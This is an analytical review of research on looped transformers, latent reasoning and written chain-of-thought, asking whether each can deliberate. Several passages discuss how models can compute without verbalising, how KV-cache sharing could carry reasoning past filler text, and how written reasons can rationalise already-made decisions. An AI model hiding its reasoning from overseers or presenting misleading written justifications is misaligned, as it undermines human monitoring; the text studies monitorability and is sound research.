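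The argument's weak premise is that a pass through an ordinary network is always a reaction. In Sloman's account, deliberating means representing possible steps and choosing among them, and a deep enough feed-forward network could do that. The argument does show that anything true of a 44-layer network with repeated weights is also true of 22 layers looped twice, but it doesn't establish whether either of them deliberates. It also doesn't cover training, where looped models have sometimes learned procedures that ordinary networks of the same depth did not learn.

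### Deeper reaction, wordless thought or a matter of degree

Raschka comes closest to the view that looping is only a deeper reaction, although he doesn't use those words. He calls looping a "tiny architectural tweak" that adds computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do. He accepts that a model with more loops may write fewer intermediate steps, but expects the same from a larger model without loops.

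Measurements on language models support this view. *Think-at-Hard* (2025) reports that over 73% of next tokens were already right after the first loop. It concludes that later loops refine the first prediction and don't look further ahead. If a loop mostly makes the next word more accurate, calling it a thought adds little. However, the average could hide a few tokens where the loops do much more.

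Others describe loops as thinking without words. Huginn's name reflects this idea, and Saunshi and colleagues call the results of successive loops "latent thoughts". Korbak and colleagues use similar language when they warn that such models might not need to verbalise any of their thoughts.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) give this view some of its best support in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*. They trained small looped transformers to simulate simple machines. Each prompt gave a machine's rules, such as "in state A, input 0 leads to state B and output 1", followed by 32 inputs, and the model had to give the final state and output. It worked through the inputs in order, getting the result of the first at loop 1, the second at loop 2, and so on.

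At loop 8, the researchers replaced the hidden vector at the eighth input with one from a run whose earlier inputs had led to a different state. The model then gave the states and outputs of that other run for all 24 remaining inputs. This held for all 237 pairs of runs where the swap should have made a difference, in each of ten trained models. The hidden vector served as a written intermediate result would, since every later step started from it. But each input leads to only one next state, so the model had no alternatives to weigh.

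On a third view, reacting and deliberating differ only in degree, and serial depth can measure the difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Sheffield and colleagues provide measures of serial depth, although neither group equates depth with deliberation. Sheffield and colleagues offer theirs as a proxy for how much serial thinking a model could do without putting it into words. This approach treats loops and ordinary layers alike and doesn't require a definition of a thought.

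Depth limits how much a network can deliberate, but does not show that it deliberates at all. A network that adds 1 to a number a thousand times performs a long chain of dependent steps without choosing between alternatives, while one that compares two short routes might need only a few layers. A better method can also require less depth, as in the graph puzzle.

### Connecting A to H without choosing a route

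Spreading marks from vertex to vertex takes eight rounds to connect A with H, and repeated doubling takes three. Doubling skips the intermediate steps a person would write, but it also never makes a choice. At C, a person has to choose between D, a dead end, and R, which leads to H. Doubling fills in a table with an entry for every pair of vertices, and after three rounds all 144 entries are true because every vertex in the puzzle connects to every other. The table doesn't distinguish D from R, since D also connects to H by a path back through C.

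The network has then solved an eight-step problem without representing any route as a possibility. It passes the test of serial dependence, because each round builds on the one before, but it fails the test of comparison. This table would not be enough for it to output the best next move at C.

Marvin Minsky drew a similar distinction in *The Emotion Machine* (Part V, "Levels of Mental Activities"). In his example, a woman called Joan sees a car coming and reacts in a way she has learned. Later she considers several things she might say at a meeting and tries to choose the best. Minsky counts only the second as deliberative thinking. Joan's reaction to the car could involve many steps of processing in her brain without being a choice between options.

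### Reaching an answer, keeping it and building on it

It is also possible that the important distinction is whether a process can settle a step, keep the result and return to it, rather than whether it uses loops or text. Zhou and colleagues don't discuss deliberation, but their experiments separate these abilities.

Models trained only on the final answer were always right at loop 32, the last loop in training, but then lost the answer they had computed. Their accuracy fell to 61% one loop later and to 22% at loop 64. The researchers then changed the training so that each example tested the result after one randomly chosen input, instead of always the last. Models trained this way still gave the right final answer 99.8% of the time at loop 64.

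Even these models couldn't build on a result as soon as it appeared. When the researchers froze the hidden vector for each input at the loop where its result first became readable, final-answer accuracy fell from 100% to 4%. When they froze it two loops later, accuracy was 99.8%. The maze network from 2022 behaved similarly. It solved none of 32 mazes when each pixel was frozen as soon as its answer appeared, but all 32 when the freeze came four loops later.

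Zhou and colleagues don't know what changes in those extra loops. The hidden vector may carry information about timing or order that later steps need. But the result shows that an answer can be readable in the hidden state before the model can use it. The evidence comes mainly from small models on one artificial task, so we can infer little from it about how common the problem is in language models.

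Li, Muhtar and colleagues found a related failure in the Tiny Recursive Model, the small puzzle solver. Its accuracy on very hard Sudokus peaked at 62.2% and fell to 58.1% in longer runs. In the second half of those runs, it put a wrong number at least once in 21% of the cells it had previously filled in correctly.

Their remedy, InfiLoop, controls how much of each new result the model accepts. If *h* is the current state and *z* the state the block proposes, the next state is

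*h* + γ × (*z* − *h*),

where γ is between 0 and 1 and depends on a learned score for *z*. If the state is 5 and the block proposes 9, a γ of 0.9 moves it to 8.6, and a γ of 0.05 moves it only to 5.2. A model with this connection overwrote 2.4% of its correct cells. Among puzzles that both models solved, it kept every solution for the next 36 updates, while the Tiny Recursive Model lost 20%. The best version solved 97.9% of the Sudokus.

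The connection gives little weight to proposals while a puzzle is unsolved, accepts the one that completes it, and then hardly changes the state. The researchers call this self-verification. A score that only tracked the model's confidence could produce the same pattern, so it isn't clear that the model checks its answer against the rules of Sudoku.

These findings suggest that a loop doesn't keep its results automatically but can learn to. If deliberation depends on keeping and reusing results, two models with the same number of loops could differ in whether they deliberate because of how their developers trained or connected them.

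### The four tests on three kinds of model

The table applies the four tests to Nanbeige's design, to models such as Ouro and Huginn that can stop early, and to ordinary transformers that write out their reasoning.

| Test | Two fixed loops | Loops with a halting rule | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dependence | Possible within the effective depth | Shown by patching in small models | Strong between neighbouring steps |
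| Comparison | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | Text can set out alternatives, but they may not determine the choice |
| Effort | No | In small models, much less clearly in language models | Length varies, but not always usefully |
| Revision | One further loop can change a result | Later loops both correct and spoil answers | Possible, but it may not end |

Nanbeige does no better on these tests than an ordinary 44-layer model would, as the unrolling argument implies. Its second loop can use and change the results of the first, but the upper half of any deep stack of layers can do the same with the results of the lower half.

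A halting rule strengthens the case that looped models adjust their effort, although nobody has shown that large language models generally spend more loops on harder problems. As for revision, Olszowiec and colleagues found that a majority vote over the predictions from all the loops was never better than the best single loop. Successive loops evidently don't correct one another's mistakes the way independent opinions can.

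In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) traced how each reasoning step affects later ones. For written reasoning, they altered the hidden state at the end of one step and measured how the probability of the right answer changed at each later step. On school math problems, the main effect was usually on the next step, so the solution formed something close to a chain. In Coconut and CODI, which reason in continuous thoughts, the effects often skipped steps, and some thoughts mattered much more than others. In several of these models, erasing a single thought could change 10% to 20% of math answers, or more, and generally fewer answers to commonsense questions.

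The length of written reasoning varies widely. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines 1,276 decisions about which direction to move. The middle half took between 642 and 2,605 tokens each, and the longest took 9,733. But longer reasoning isn't always more useful. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes "doom looping", in which a model keeps correcting itself without making progress. One model generated thousands of tokens about the title of a television episode. It could revise its answer, but it treated each uncertain correction as evidence for the next.

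### What text adds

Choosing a token commits the model to one option. The hidden state before the choice might make R slightly or much more likely than D, but if the model chooses R, the next pass receives the same vector for R either way. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) describes this as a reset that removes small errors. It proves that errors too small to change any chosen token can't change the written answer, which is almost true by definition.

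Without such a reset, errors can build up. Suppose each step adds random noise of the same size and multiplies any existing error by a factor of at most *L*. After *M* steps, the formula of Zou and colleagues puts the expected squared error at

(1 − *L*²ᴹ) / (1 − *L*²)

times the error from a single step. With eight steps and *L* = 1.2, that is about 40. With *L* = 0.5 it is only 1.33, and further steps hardly increase it. So a loop that shrinks errors can also keep them under control.

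However, if a loop shrinks every difference, it also shrinks the difference between an intermediate result of 6 and one of 7. At *L* = 0.5, that difference falls from 1 to 1/256 after eight loops. Because tokens are discrete, writing the result down keeps 6 and 7 apart while removing the noise around them. A loop can do the same if it learns to have several fixed points, like the earlier loop that moves 0.6 towards 1 and 0.4 towards 0.

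The drawback of committing is that a model may choose a path before it has enough information. Zou and colleagues cite Coconut's success on ProsQA as evidence that continuous thoughts keep more options open. This is poor evidence, because pause tokens did almost as well on ProsQA.

Text is also a lasting record. Once a model has written "C connects to R", later passes can attend to those words as often as needed, and nothing overwrites them. Zhou and colleagues tested a comparable condition in their freezing experiments. When they stored each answer outside the network at the loop where it first appeared, all 32 answers stayed correct, whereas freezing the hidden vectors at the same loops ruined the computation. Unlike written reasoning, however, this storage did not feed the answers back to the model.

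Each written token also gives the model a new position, with its own keys and values at every layer. A looped model reuses the positions it already has, unless its designers add blank ones in advance, as in LOTUS. But writing adds positions slowly, one token at a time. In Xu and Sato's tests on graphs with 32 vertices, models that wrote out 16 steps decided connectivity correctly 81% of the time, rising to 88% with 32 steps and 100% with 64. A looped model reached 99% with six loops, though each loop updated every position at once.

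Finally, sampling lets a model produce different answers to the same problem. Xu and Sato had models generate random colourings of a graph so that neighbouring vertices had different colours. The model that wrote out its steps covered the valid colourings fairly evenly, while the looped model kept producing a smaller set of them. Sampling can generate alternatives, but it doesn't compare them, so ten solutions written separately are only ten guesses unless something uses the differences between them to choose.

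### Where the text and the computation differ

Written and hidden reasoning overlap, because a model that writes reads the keys and values in its cache at each pass as well as the words. The cache can hold much more than the words express. At the token "K", for example, a layer might already have computed that K leads to C. Small errors in the cache also survive, so choosing a token resets less than Zou and colleagues' argument suggests.

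In an ordinary transformer, the cache adds no information of its own, since anyone with the model could recompute it from the text. But people who read the text still can't see everything the model computed while processing it.

The written reasons may also have little to do with the decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an outside tool. A simple probe could often predict the decision before the model began its reasoning, in some cases before it had generated any tokens. Pushing the hidden state towards the opposite decision changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

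An early prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless. Some decisions are easy, and a model could start with a strong preference that further reasoning could still change. At the low end of the range, some models usually kept their original decision. But the rationalisations are a problem for anyone who treats written reasons as a direct view of deliberation, because a model can write a clear comparison of two options after it has already chosen one.

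*The belief-action gap in language model agents* measures when a model chooses an action separately from when it announces the choice. The researchers stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points in each decision and checked which action the model preferred. They counted the model as committed from the point where its preference no longer changed. They also looked for a commitment in the text and found a clear one in only 753 of the 1,276 decisions (59%).

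Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model that must write out its reasoning to solve a task and one that merely tends to. Written reasoning is much better evidence of deliberation in the first case, because the steps have to pass through the text. The same model may fall into either case, depending on how hard the task is. As models learn to do more in a single pass, reasoning they once had to write out can become a commentary on a process that no longer depends on it.

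### Models that loop and write

A model could keep its options and intermediate results in the text and use loops to work out which one to write next. *Think-at-Hard* uses loops this way. It stops looping on most tokens once the prediction seems good enough and continues on the hard ones. Its later loops also use a small set of extra weights, because correcting a prediction is a different task from making the first one.

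Such a model could pass all four tests even if neither its loops nor its text passed all four alone. Suppose it writes "From C I can go to D or R" and then loops before it writes "R". It lists its options in the text but compares them in its hidden state, so a reader can't see why it chose R.

Sharing the cache between loops can make the division even less clear. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* gives the example of a model with ten loops per token but only five cache slots per token. Loop 6 overwrites the slot that loop 1 used. At the next token, loop 1 reads that slot and so gets a result from loop 6. The computation can then advance by about five loops per token, or 200 loops over forty tokens, without its results passing through the words, which could be filler.

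The same post tested OpenAI's models on long chains of simple calculations, with space after each line but no written reasoning. Astra handled chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. Statistical shortcuts explain part of this lead, but it was still about threefold on versions designed to prevent them. Better training could also explain the result, so it doesn't show that Astra shares a cache between loops. But OpenAI puts Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so the result is evidence against judging how much a model can do silently by depth alone.

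Korbak and colleagues suggest altering a model's written reasoning to see whether the outcome changes. In a model that both loops and writes, one could replace "C connects to R" with filler of the same length and let it continue. If the model still reached H, it didn't need those words, although it may have needed the extra positions. If it failed, one could replace the line with "C connects to D" to see whether the model follows the false step or corrects it.
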